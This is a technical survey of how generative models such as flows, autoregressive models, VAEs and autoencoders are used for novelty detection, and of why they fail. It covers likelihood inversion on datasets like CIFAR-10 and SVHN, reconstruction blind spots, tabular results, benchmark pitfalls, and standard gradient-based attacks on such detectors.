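# How generative novelty detectors fail on ordinary outliers and under attack: likelihood, reconstruction error and generative classifiers

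## How generative models are used to flag unfamiliar inputs

Novelty detection, also called anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection, is the task of flagging inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and all others are called outliers. Generative models learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data, and most can also score how well an input fits that data. A detector can compute this score for each input and reject those that fit poorly.

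### Bishop's proposal and its appeal

Christopher Bishop proposed using generative models to flag unfamiliar inputs in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). He argued that industry was slow to adopt neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and that novel inputs were an important source of error. He described a quantitative measure of novelty and tested it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with first suggesting generative models for this task. It describes his decision rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood, which rejects an input if the model assigns it too low a density and accepts it otherwise, however high the density.

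The rule needs no examples of outliers. *Novelty detection for the identification of abnormalities*, which applies it to vibration in jet engines, points out that only the normal class needs to be defined. *A review of novelty detection* (2014) likewise describes the method as suited to cases where abnormal data are too scarce to model, such as critical systems with long records of normal operation.

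A density model can also flag inputs that an ordinary, discriminative classifier labels with confidence. Such a classifier models only the probability of each label given the input, and it must divide that probability among the labels it has, even for an input that belongs to none of them. Suppose two equally common classes of one-dimensional data follow bell curves centred at −1 and +1, each with variance 1. By a formula that Bishop derives in *Neural Networks* (1995), the probability of the +1 class at input $x$ is then $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. At $x = 10$, far from both classes, this is 0.999999998. The density of the +1 class at the same point is about $10^{-18}$, against 0.4 at its centre, so a density threshold rejects the input. Image classifiers can likewise give confident labels to synthetic images that people find unrecognisable. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick,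 Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a case in which rotating a handwritten digit produced a confident wrong label.

Another argument is that a density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, so training that raises it on the observed data must lower it elsewhere. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, describe this as the naive case for expecting a sufficiently powerful model to detect outliers. The argument's weakness is that the constraint does not determine where the density falls.

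Thresholding $p(x)$ alone also implicitly assumes that outliers are spread evenly over the whole input space. If outliers had a known density $q(x)$, the rule with the fewest errors would reject $x$ whenever $p(x)/q(x)$ fell below a constant. This is equivalent to a threshold on $p(x)$ only when $q(x)$ is constant, but real outliers may cluster where $p(x)$ is high.

### Three scores

The likelihood score is $\log p(x)$, the logarithm of the density that the model assigns to the input. A low value signals novelty.

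Reconstruction error is

$$\|x - g(f(x))\|^2,$$

where an encoder $f$ compresses the input and a decoder $g$ rebuilds it. The error is the squared difference between the two versions, summed over all pixels, and a high value signals novelty.

The class-conditional score is $\log p(x \mid y)$, the log-density of the input under a model of class $y$ alone. A generative classifier computes it for every class and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

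$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y} p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

Here $p(y)$ is the frequency of the class. The classifier picks the label with the largest $p(y \mid x)$, and it can decline to answer in two ways. Bishop describes a reject option for ambiguous inputs, which refuses an input when even the largest $p(y \mid x)$ is below a threshold. *High-Dimensional Probability Estimation with Deep Density Models* (2013) instead uses a density test for unfamiliar inputs, which rejects an input when $p(x \mid y)$ is below a threshold for every class. In the example with two bell curves, the input 0 lies midway between the classes. Both labels are equally probable, so the reject option refuses it, although its density under each class is fairly high, at 0.24. The input 10 passes the reject option, and only the density test flags it as unfamiliar.

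### How each family of models produces its score

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $h$ that maps an image $x$ to a latent vector $z = h(x)$ of the same length. The designer gives $z$ a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and the change-of-variables formula then yields an exact density for the image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(h(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right|.$$

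The determinant corrects for how much $h$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. It would be slow to compute for an arbitrary network, so RealNVP and Glow, the two flows that researchers have tested most, use coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input in half, copies one half unchanged, and scales and shifts the other half by amounts that a small network computes from the copied half. The log-determinant of the layer is then the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors. Both flows reorder or mix the entries between layers so that the same ones are not copied unchanged every time.

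Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ put the pixels in a fixed order and write the probability of the image as a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

The network outputs a distribution over the possible intensities for each pixel value, and masks inside the network prevent that distribution from depending on later pixels. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the image's actual values, which is the model's exact log-likelihood for the image. Smooth regions score highly because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours.

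In a variational autoencoder (VAE), a latent code $z$ is drawn from a simple prior $p(z)$ and a decoder turns the code into a distribution over images. The exact likelihood would require an integral over all codes. An encoder therefore proposes likely codes $q(z \mid x)$ for each image, and training maximises a lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

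The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction of the image. The Kullback–Leibler term, which measures how far one distribution is from another, penalizes codes that stray from the prior. Detectors use either the bound itself or a tighter estimate that averages over many sampled codes.

Plain autoencoders do not assign probabilities to inputs. The encoder compresses each image into a bottleneck, a code with far fewer numbers than the image, and training minimises the average reconstruction error on normal data. Using this error to detect unfamiliar inputs relies on the assumption that, with such a small code, the network can learn to reconstruct only what is common in the normal data and will reconstruct anything else badly. But the training objective does not require it to reconstruct other inputs badly. Reconstruction error has no constraint like the rule that a density must integrate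 to one, so it can be low everywhere.

Diffusion models start from a clean image $x$ and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at many levels $t$:

$$x_t = a_t x + b_t \epsilon,$$

with $a_t$ shrinking and $b_t$ growing as $t$ rises. A network learns to predict the noise from $x_t$ and $t$. A detector can draw several scores from it. Summing the prediction errors over all levels with suitable weights gives a bound on the log-likelihood. Alternatively, the detector adds noise up to a chosen level, lets the network remove it, and measures how far the result lies from the original, so that the noise level does the work of the bottleneck. If the network also takes a class label as input, the same errors approximate $\log p(x \mid y)$ and can drive a generative classifier.

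Most likelihood tests leave out generative adversarial networks (GANs). Nalisnick and colleagues excluded them because evaluating a GAN's likelihood was an open problem.

### Image sets, units and thresholds

The same few public image sets recur throughout this research:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- FashionMNIST holds greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags at the same size.
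- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 by 32 pixels.
- SVHN holds colour crops of house numbers from street photographs, also 32 by 32.
- CelebA holds photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers crop and shrink to fit the model.

Experimenters usually train a model on one image dataset and take outliers from another whose images are the same size. Image size matters because log-likelihood is a sum over pixel values, so its magnitude grows with their number. Bits per dimension removes this dependence by dividing by the number of values, $D$. It equals $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, and a lower figure means a more likely image. A flow's $p(x)$ is a density, which gives a probability only when integrated over a region. Nalisnick and colleagues use the standard method of adding a little random noise to the pixels during training, which relates the density to the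 probability of the discrete image. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average total is about 10,640 bits. At this size, a reduction of 0.1 bits per dimension multiplies an image's likelihood by about $2^{307}$.

The operator turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold, commonly the value that 95% of held-out in-distribution images pass. The images must be held out because a model may fit its training images too closely. For this reason, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) calibrate on a separate validation set in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They also reject inputs with unusually high likelihood, reasoning that samples from a high-dimensional distribution fall in a "typical set" that can exclude its densest points.

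Suppose four in-distribution images score 3.1, 3.3, 3.5 and 3.9 bits per dimension, and three outliers score 3.4, 4.2 and 4.6. A threshold of 3.6 flags two of the three outliers and one of the four normal images. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random outlier scores as more novel than a random in-distribution input, with 0.5 for chance. The outlier has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the outliers are instead very plain images that score 2.2, 2.4 and 3.2, the outlier has the higher score in only one pair, the AUROC falls to 0.08, and the threshold flags none of them. This is likelihood inversion, in which outliers receive higher likelihood than in-distribution data. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.92, but knowing to reverse it requires already having the outliers.

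A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be unusable. If one input in a thousand is an outlier and the threshold flags 5% of normal inputs, the operator gets about fifty false alarms for every outlier caught.

### The attacker

The outliers discussed so far are ordinary ones that nobody altered to fool the detector. An attacker crafts inputs to fool it, and a claim about robustness means little unless it specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and what they are trying to achieve.

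A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how changing each pixel affects the score. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe scores or verdicts, or attack a substitute model and hope the same attack works on the real one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the input around the detector and often has a further aim, such as getting an image past the detector and also making a classifier mislabel it.

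Attacks are often limited to small perturbations, in which no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a person would hardly notice the difference, and the image still shows the same thing. Other attacks may rewrite the image entirely. These are easier to carry out, but their results are harder to interpret because the search might end at a genuine in-distribution image, which a detector should accept.

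An attacker can make an outlier score as familiar, to get a forbidden or meaningless input past the filter, or make a normal input look novel, to flood the operator with false alarms or block legitimate inputs. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) carry out both attacks on flow-based models in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, and give medical imaging as a setting where a manipulated score could lead to a false diagnosis.

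The standard search tool is projected gradient descent, which repeats one step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)})\big)\Big).$$

The gradient of the attacker's objective $J$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase $J$. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far every value moves. The projection then returns the image to the permitted region, within $\epsilon$ of the original and within the valid range of intensities. Against a likelihood detector, the attacker sets $J = \log p(x)$ to hide an outlier or $J = -\log p(x)$ to make a normal input look novel. To hide an outlier from an autoencoder, the attacker sets $J$ to the negative of the reconstruction error.

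### What each kind of evidence can establish

Tests on ordinary outliers measure how one detector performs on one pair of image sets. A clear failure refutes the general claim that unfamiliar inputs receive low density, while a success supports it only for the outliers tested. These tests also don't show why a detector fails. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem list four explanations by other researchers of why outliers can receive higher likelihoods than familiar data, and add a fifth.

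Controlled experiments can separate rival explanations by changing one property of the images or the model, holding the rest fixed, and measuring how the score changes. The result identifies a cause in the models studied, but other architectures would have to be tested separately.

A proof can cover every model that meets its assumptions, including a perfect model that no laboratory could train, but it may not apply to the models used in practice. Pope and colleagues, for instance, derive the most damaging perturbation exactly for a linear flow, whose output is Gaussian, but use experiments for Glow and RealNVP.

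How well a repaired score works depends heavily on how its designers chose the settings. In the typicality paper, Nalisnick and colleagues cite a study in which a VAE-based score worked well only when the researchers could tune it on anomalous data. A repair that needs such tuning loses the main attraction of Bishop's rule, which was that it required no anomalous data.

A successful attack proves that an input can deceive the detector, but not that anyone would encounter that input by chance. If an attack fails, a better-designed one may still succeed against the same detector, because the failure shows only that one search, with a particular budget and objective, did not find a deceptive input.

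## Tests of likelihood on ordinary outliers

Nalisnick and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether deep generative models give unfamiliar inputs low likelihood. In 2018 they and two other groups tested this on images, and all three found ordinary outliers that a model scored as more likely than images from its own dataset.

### The first experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They then computed the average bits per dimension for unseen images from each model's own dataset and for outliers of the same image size, using MNIST digits for the FashionMNIST model and SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model. In both cases the outliers needed about one bit per dimension fewer, although the researchers had expected them to need more.

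Their Glow was smaller than the original, to fit on one graphics processor, but it modelled CIFAR-10 almost as well (3.46 bits per dimension against a published 3.35). A better model does not remove the effect either. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) repeated the test with a PixelCNN that fitted both training sets more closely, and found gaps of nearly the same size. They also added two outlier sets, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and CelebA.

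| Model | Trained on | Bits per dimension, own test images | Bits per dimension, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (Nalisnick and colleagues) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 | MNIST 1.833 |
| Glow (Nalisnick and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | SVHN 2.389 |
| PixelCNN (Zhang and colleagues) | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | MNIST 1.50, KMNIST 2.48 |
| PixelCNN (Zhang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | SVHN 2.13, CelebA 3.33 |

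With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the average SVHN house number takes about 3,300 fewer bits to encode than the average CIFAR-10 photograph. Histograms of the scores showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted towards higher likelihood, so the difference does not come from a few extreme images. A threshold that rejects unlikely images would therefore reject CIFAR-10 photographs before it rejected most house numbers. Both outlier sets contain ordinary images, so the failure occurs without an adversary.

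The models had still learned something specific to their training data. A Glow model trained on SVHN needed only 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, compared with 2.389 for one trained on CIFAR-10. But a likelihood detector compares different inputs under a single model, so it doesn't use this difference between models.

The same inversion appeared when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA and tested it on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 other classes). RealNVP behaved like Glow. A PixelCNN and a VAE also showed the inversion on both of the original pairs, so the effect does not depend on how a flow computes its density.

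Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN almost unchanged. Stopping early would not have helped either, because SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10 throughout training.

These models also assign some images much higher likelihood than house numbers. A uniform grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 Glow, about a quarter of the SVHN figure, while random noise scored 15.773. Tests on existing datasets can't show how high an outlier's likelihood can go, because they only cover images that someone has collected.

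### Two near-simultaneous reports

In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) found the same inversion while developing a score that combines several models. A single Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.075 on SVHN.

The same Glow did much better on some other outliers. Its AUROC was 0.756 on CelebA, 0.938 on shrunken ImageNet photographs and 1.00 on two kinds of random noise. On upside-down CIFAR-10 images it was 0.506, about chance. Mirrored images also scored at about chance, but this is hardly a fault, because a mirrored truck still looks like an ordinary truck.

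Choi and colleagues also trained a VAE on FashionMNIST. It scored 0.423 on MNIST, a much milder inversion than Glow's, and 0.568 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Its reconstructions of the MNIST digits were barely recognisable, but the pixel errors were about as large as those for clothing, so the likelihood estimate could not separate the two.

The third report came from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Their main subject was a way of training detectors on known outliers, but they first measured how a PixelCNN++ trained only on CIFAR-10 performed without it:

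| Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 0.932 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.764 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.748 |
| Textures | 0.694 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 |
| Two-valued noise | 0.442 |
| SVHN | 0.158 |
| Mean | 0.658 |

A threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the house numbers would also reject 98.8% of CIFAR-10 images.

### Direction and benchmark averages

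The failure depends on which dataset the model learns from. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, it gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, as a detector should. A Glow trained on MNIST likewise gave FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST. They attribute SVHN's higher likelihood to its pixel values, which have roughly the same averages as CIFAR-10's but vary less.

Later studies measured the asymmetry. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained RealNVP on images converted into 1,024 roughly independent components. The table shows their results and those of Choi and colleagues' VAEs in both directions.

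| Varied dataset / plainer dataset | Model | AUROC, trained on the varied dataset | AUROC, trained on the plainer dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | VAE (Choi and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | RealNVP (Kim and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | RealNVP (Kim and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| CelebA / SVHN | RealNVP (Kim and colleagues) | 0.12 | 1.00 |

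A near-perfect result with one dataset for training and another as outliers is therefore no evidence that the detector works when the two are swapped. A likelihood detector trained on house numbers would make almost no errors when tested against photographs, but if retrained on photographs, it would accept house numbers more readily than the photographs themselves.

Averaging over dataset pairs can hide this. The two directions for CIFAR-10 and SVHN average 0.61, as if the detector were slightly better than chance in both. Hendrycks and colleagues' mean of 0.658 gives a similar impression, although their model separates Gaussian noise perfectly and gets most comparisons with SVHN backwards. The mean also depends on the choice of outlier sets. It falls to 0.578 without the synthetic ones, which are the two kinds of noise and the blobs. A benchmark with more noise and fewer SVHN images would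 make the same model look good, so the result for the worst pair is at least as informative as the mean.

AUROC can hide failures even without averaging over very different kinds of outliers, because it gives no special weight to the outliers that are hardest to catch. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested language models trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Their character-level model had a mean AUROC of 0.775 over several sets of unfamiliar text, but catching 90% of the unfamiliar passages meant flagging, on average, 99% of the familiar ones.

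### Models that rank SVHN correctly

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, argued that the inversion was a fault of particular models. They first showed that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A linear classifier separates MNIST from FashionMNIST perfectly, and a network with three hidden units can distinguish most CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images. Training these classifiers requires examples of the outliers, though.

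They then fitted a single Gaussian to CIFAR-10, with a full covariance matrix that records how every pair of pixel values varies together. This very simple model reached an AUROC of 1.0 against SVHN. Two masked autoregressive flows (MAFs), in which the shift and scale of each value depend on all the values before it, also reached 1.0. The MAFs used dense networks, which connect every unit to every input, whereas Glow and PixelCNN use convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels.

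Results on FashionMNIST against MNIST were weaker. The Gaussian scored 0.865, a small MAF 0.918 and a much larger MAF 0.735, while a more flexible kind of flow performed at chance. The larger MAF was a worse detector than the small one even though it fitted the data better, giving in-distribution test images far higher likelihood.

These results show that a density model need not assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, but they do not identify which part of Glow or PixelCNN causes this inversion. Just and Ghosal suspected convolutions and coupling layers, but PixelCNN produces the inversion without coupling layers, and Kim and colleagues' RealNVP produced it with dense networks in place of convolutions. The models also differ in size, training and preprocessing.

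### Tabular data

Likelihood has a much better record on tables of measurements or transactions, which are common in practical uses of novelty detection. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE only on legitimate credit-card transactions, and its likelihood estimate separated legitimate from fraudulent transactions with an AUROC of 0.946. A classifier trained with examples of fraud reached 0.991.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger test on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection for comparing anomaly detectors. They trained a flow called NICE on half of the normal rows in each dataset. NICE uses coupling layers that shift values without scaling them. They tested it on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies, and compared it with 13 other detectors over ten repeated trials. The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, against 0.836 for the next best method. It ranked in the top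 two on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on 6%.

The AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, yeast, where it was 0.465. It was below 0.6 on four others. Eight of the 13 rival detectors also scored below 0.5 on yeast, and the best of the 13 scored only 0.632, so the dataset seems to be hard for every method.

The researchers chose one configuration for each method by maximising its average AUROC over all the tabular datasets, which requires labelled anomalies. Every method had this advantage, so the ranking is reasonably fair, but a user without labelled anomalies for tuning might get worse results than these.

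Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC should count as "counterintuitive" only when other detectors do much better on the same data. Under their definition, more than a fraction $\beta$ of the other detectors must outperform the flow, and each one that does must do so by a margin greater than $\gamma$. They tried $\beta$ from 8/13 to 12/13 and $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no tabular dataset met the definition.

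The second condition is too demanding, because one rival that barely beats the flow rules out a case even if the others beat it by far more. But the conclusion holds without that condition, since no rival beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any tabular dataset. By comparison, for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Kim and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow and more than 0.90 for other detectors.

They offer two explanations for the difference. One is dimension, since most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. They argue mathematically that when the normal data are sufficiently more varied than the outliers, extra dimensions can widen the gap by which outliers receive higher likelihoods than normal data. To test this, they cut the number of image components given to RealNVP from 1,024 to 30. With SVHN as the outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.08 to 0.35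 when the training set was CIFAR-100, and from 0.12 to 0.47 when it was CelebA. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.86.

Lower dimension therefore moved both good and bad results towards chance. But all three inverted pairs stayed below 0.5 at 30 components, an ordinary size for a table. Low dimension can explain why inversion would be mild in tabular data, but not, by itself, why it is nearly absent.

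The other explanation is that neighbouring pixels are correlated and so carry much the same information, whereas the columns of a table may record different things. Kim and colleagues measured this indirectly by estimating each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and dividing it by the number of input values. The ratio was below 0.02 for all four image datasets they examined, and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four example tables.

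The evidence linking this ratio to detection is weaker. Of the 28 tabular datasets on which the flow finished third or lower, 23 had a ratio below 0.5. That figure means little without the corresponding share for the 19 datasets on which the flow finished first or second.

The study's own tests on embeddings, which are feature vectors extracted from images or text by another network, raise a further difficulty. The flow beat every other deep method on nine of ten embedding datasets, and none of the ten met the definition of a counterintuitive case. Yet the CIFAR-10 and SVHN embeddings have estimated intrinsic dimensions of only 23 and 18 out of 512, and these ratios of about 0.04 are much closer to those of raw images than to those of tabular data.

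## Tests of autoencoder reconstruction on ordinary anomalies

Detection by reconstruction error assumes that an autoencoder trained on normal data will reconstruct anomalies badly. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, gave two reasons it might reconstruct them well. An anomaly may consist of the same small parts as normal images, such as edges and strokes. The decoder may also be flexible enough to reconstruct an anomaly from a code unlike any that normal images produce.

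Researchers often test the assumption on a labelled dataset by training on one class, treating the other classes as anomalies, and repeating this for every class. Gong and colleagues' plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.962 on MNIST but only 0.571 on CIFAR-10. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.947 on MNIST, 0.916 on FashionMNIST and 0.690 on CIFAR-10 with a different network. They used labelled anomalies to choose which version of each trained network to test, which may have inflated their scores.

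### Blind spots between and beyond the normal data

An autoencoder can miss anomalies by interpolation, when it accurately rebuilds inputs that lie between groups of normal data, or by extrapolation, when it accurately rebuilds inputs far outside them. Bouman and Heskes (2025) demonstrated both in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. They began with synthetic two-column tables, which let them plot the reconstruction error at every point. One table held one bell-shaped cluster of 100 points, another held two such clusters, and a third held noisy points along a parabola. Most of their networks compressed the two columns into one number through a hidden layer of five units, then expanded that number back into two columns.

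Some networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. When trained on the single cluster, such a network reconstructed points almost perfectly in a region well outside the data, with lower error than in much of the area the normal points occupied. With the parabola, these outside regions were even larger. Bouman and Heskes attribute this to the network acting as a linear map beyond the edge of the data, where no more units switch on or off. They prove that linear autoencoders can reconstruct arbitrarily distant points. The ReLU network trained on two clusters also reconstructed points in the gap between them.

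Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs, prevented the extrapolation. The low-error region ended about where the data did with the single cluster, but with two clusters, a band across the gap between them had a lower error than many normal points. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks because the gradients shrink from layer to layer.

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on selected MNIST digits. They decoded a grid of possible codes into images, passed each image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

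| Normal digits | Image found | Its error | Lowest error of any normal training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | A shape resembling none of the three, from a code outside the normal groups | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | A blend of both digits, from a code between the two groups | 0.022 | 1.61 |

A code of two numbers is far too small for a network to learn to copy every input. Copying, which some researchers blame for such failures, therefore cannot explain these results.

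The search was likely to find low errors, though, because the decoder had produced each image and the encoder only had to map it back to its original code. Bouman and Heskes note that a real image with the same code could have a different error. Their experiment therefore proves that some anomalies have low errors, but not that ordinary anomalies often do. One low-error region decoded to a slanted 1, which a detector should accept.

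Whether the blind spots appeared also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some vanished after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and returned after the next. A user with only normal data therefore can't reliably judge whether a particular network will miss future anomalies.

### Ordinary digits that pass as normal

Yamaç and colleagues reproduced the network for 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits, which nobody had altered. It had an AUROC of 0.866, and versions with a larger code did somewhat better. But performance varied greatly between digits. In a two-stage version, with a threshold that flagged between 2% and 5% of each normal digit, reconstruction error gave these detection rates, averaged over 12 runs:

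| Anomalous digit | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5% |
| 0 | 95.2% |
| 8 | 87.6% |
| 3 | 82.7% |
| 6 | 58.1% |
| 1 | 12.3% |
| 9 | 10.1% |

The network missed nearly nine in ten of the 1s and 9s. A 1 is little more than a stroke that also occurs in a 4 or a 7, and many 9s differ from a 4 by only a few pixels. Yamaç and colleagues also measured how much the second stage changed the first stage's code. Adding this score raised the share of 1s flagged to about 60%, but 87% of the 9s still went undetected by both scores. They attribute this to measuring error pixel by pixel, which makes a 9 seem close to the normal digits.

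The result also depends on which digits count as normal. A plain autoencoder with a code of nine numbers had an AUROC of 0.910 when 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 were normal, but 0.704 when every digit except 1, 3 and 7 was normal. The number of normal digits can't be the only cause, because the AUROC was 0.829 with just four of them (2, 3, 6 and 9). The digit 1 was an anomaly in both of the lower-scoring tests.

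### Bottleneck size and depth

In the test with 4, 5 and 7, widening the autoencoder's code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. The bottleneck is meant to let the network reconstruct only normal data well, but Yamaç and colleagues argue that a code that is too small discards what distinguishes the normal groups from one another, so the network reconstructs normal data badly too.

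They illustrated both dangers with normal points on two lines through a plane and anomalies elsewhere in that plane:

| Network | Numbers in the code | Mean error, normal test points | Mean error, anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |
| Linear | 2 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU | 2 | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |

The linear network rebuilt every point badly when its code was a single number. A code of two numbers let it represent the whole plane, so it rebuilt every point well. The ReLU network had the same code size but learned to rebuild only points near the two lines. Its perfect score applies only to these anomalies. Bouman and Heskes found that ReLU networks can fail on points further from the data.

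The effect of a very wide bottleneck was clearest when Yamaç and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for damaged photographs. Its code was three-quarters the size of the input, and they trained it on 8,693 clean photographs. It rebuilt almost everything, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of accuracy; higher is better) of 63.0 decibels for sharp video frames and 62.7 for the same frames with the strongest blur. The average AUROC was 0.568 for blur, 0.440 for rain and 0.295 for underwater images.

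The rain and underwater figures partly reflect the choice of clean images, which came from a separate high-resolution collection with different content and finer detail. For one set of blurred images, the AUROC was 0.411 against sharp versions of the same scenes but 0.162 against the separate collection.

Yamaç and colleagues also tested the pretrained VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It compresses an image to about one forty-eighth as many numbers, and this much narrower bottleneck made blur detection even worse. The VAE rebuilt sharp frames at 27.6 decibels and strongly blurred ones at 37.0, for an AUROC of 0.035. Compression discards fine detail, and a blurred image has little of it. As in likelihood inversion, the detector scores plainer images as more normal. Rain adds fine detail, and the VAE detected it better, with an average AUROC of 0.791.

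Extra depth did not help by itself. When Yamaç and colleagues placed a second autoencoder inside the first and trained it only to reconstruct, the AUROC for 4, 5 and 7 stayed at 0.893. Bouman and Heskes tried a deeper network on the parabola, with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units on each side of the code, and it still extrapolated.

### Training length

Long training is especially risky when the supposedly normal data contain a few anomalies. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, trained a network with a 32-number code on MNIST 0s, with 2s making up 5% of the training set. At first the reconstruction error fell much faster on the 0s, because they supplied most of the updates. Once that error was small, the 2s produced larger gradients and their error fell faster. By the time training converged, after more than 4,000 epochs,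 the network reconstructed both digits equally well. Stopping after 100 or 1,000 epochs preserved a gap in error between them, but the network had not yet learned to reconstruct the 0s accurately.

Reducing the share of anomalies in the training data did not solve the problem. Beggel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images accepted, where chance is 0.5. It was 0.69 when 2s made up 1% of the training set and 0.68 when they made up 0.1%. The results were the same for digits that never appeared in training, so contamination cannot be the whole explanation.

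Another likely cause is the threshold, which Beggel and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of the errors on the training images. A network that fits those images very closely will have higher errors on new normal images, and many of these errors will exceed the threshold. In the experiment with 5% contamination, false alarms did rise as training continued.

### Rebuilding from stored patterns

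Gong and colleagues tried to prevent good reconstructions of anomalies with a memory-augmented autoencoder, or MemAE. It keeps a list of $N$ stored codes $m_1, \ldots, m_N$, which it learns along with the rest of the network. The encoder turns an input into a code $z$, but the decoder receives a mixture of stored codes in its place:

$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(z, m_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z, m_j))}.$$

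The weights are largest for stored codes that point in nearly the same direction as $z$. A mixture of many stored codes could still rebuild an anomaly, so MemAE sets every weight below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. A training penalty also pushes MemAE to use few codes at a time. In one example, a MemAE trained on 5s reconstructed a 9 as a 5 of similar shape, which gave a large error.

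Gong and colleagues compared it with a plain autoencoder with the same encoder and decoder. The last three rows cover surveillance videos in which pedestrians are normal and events such as passing vehicles or fights are anomalies.

| Dataset | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, memory without sparsity | AUROC, full MemAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
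| UCSD-Ped2 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| CUHK Avenue | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
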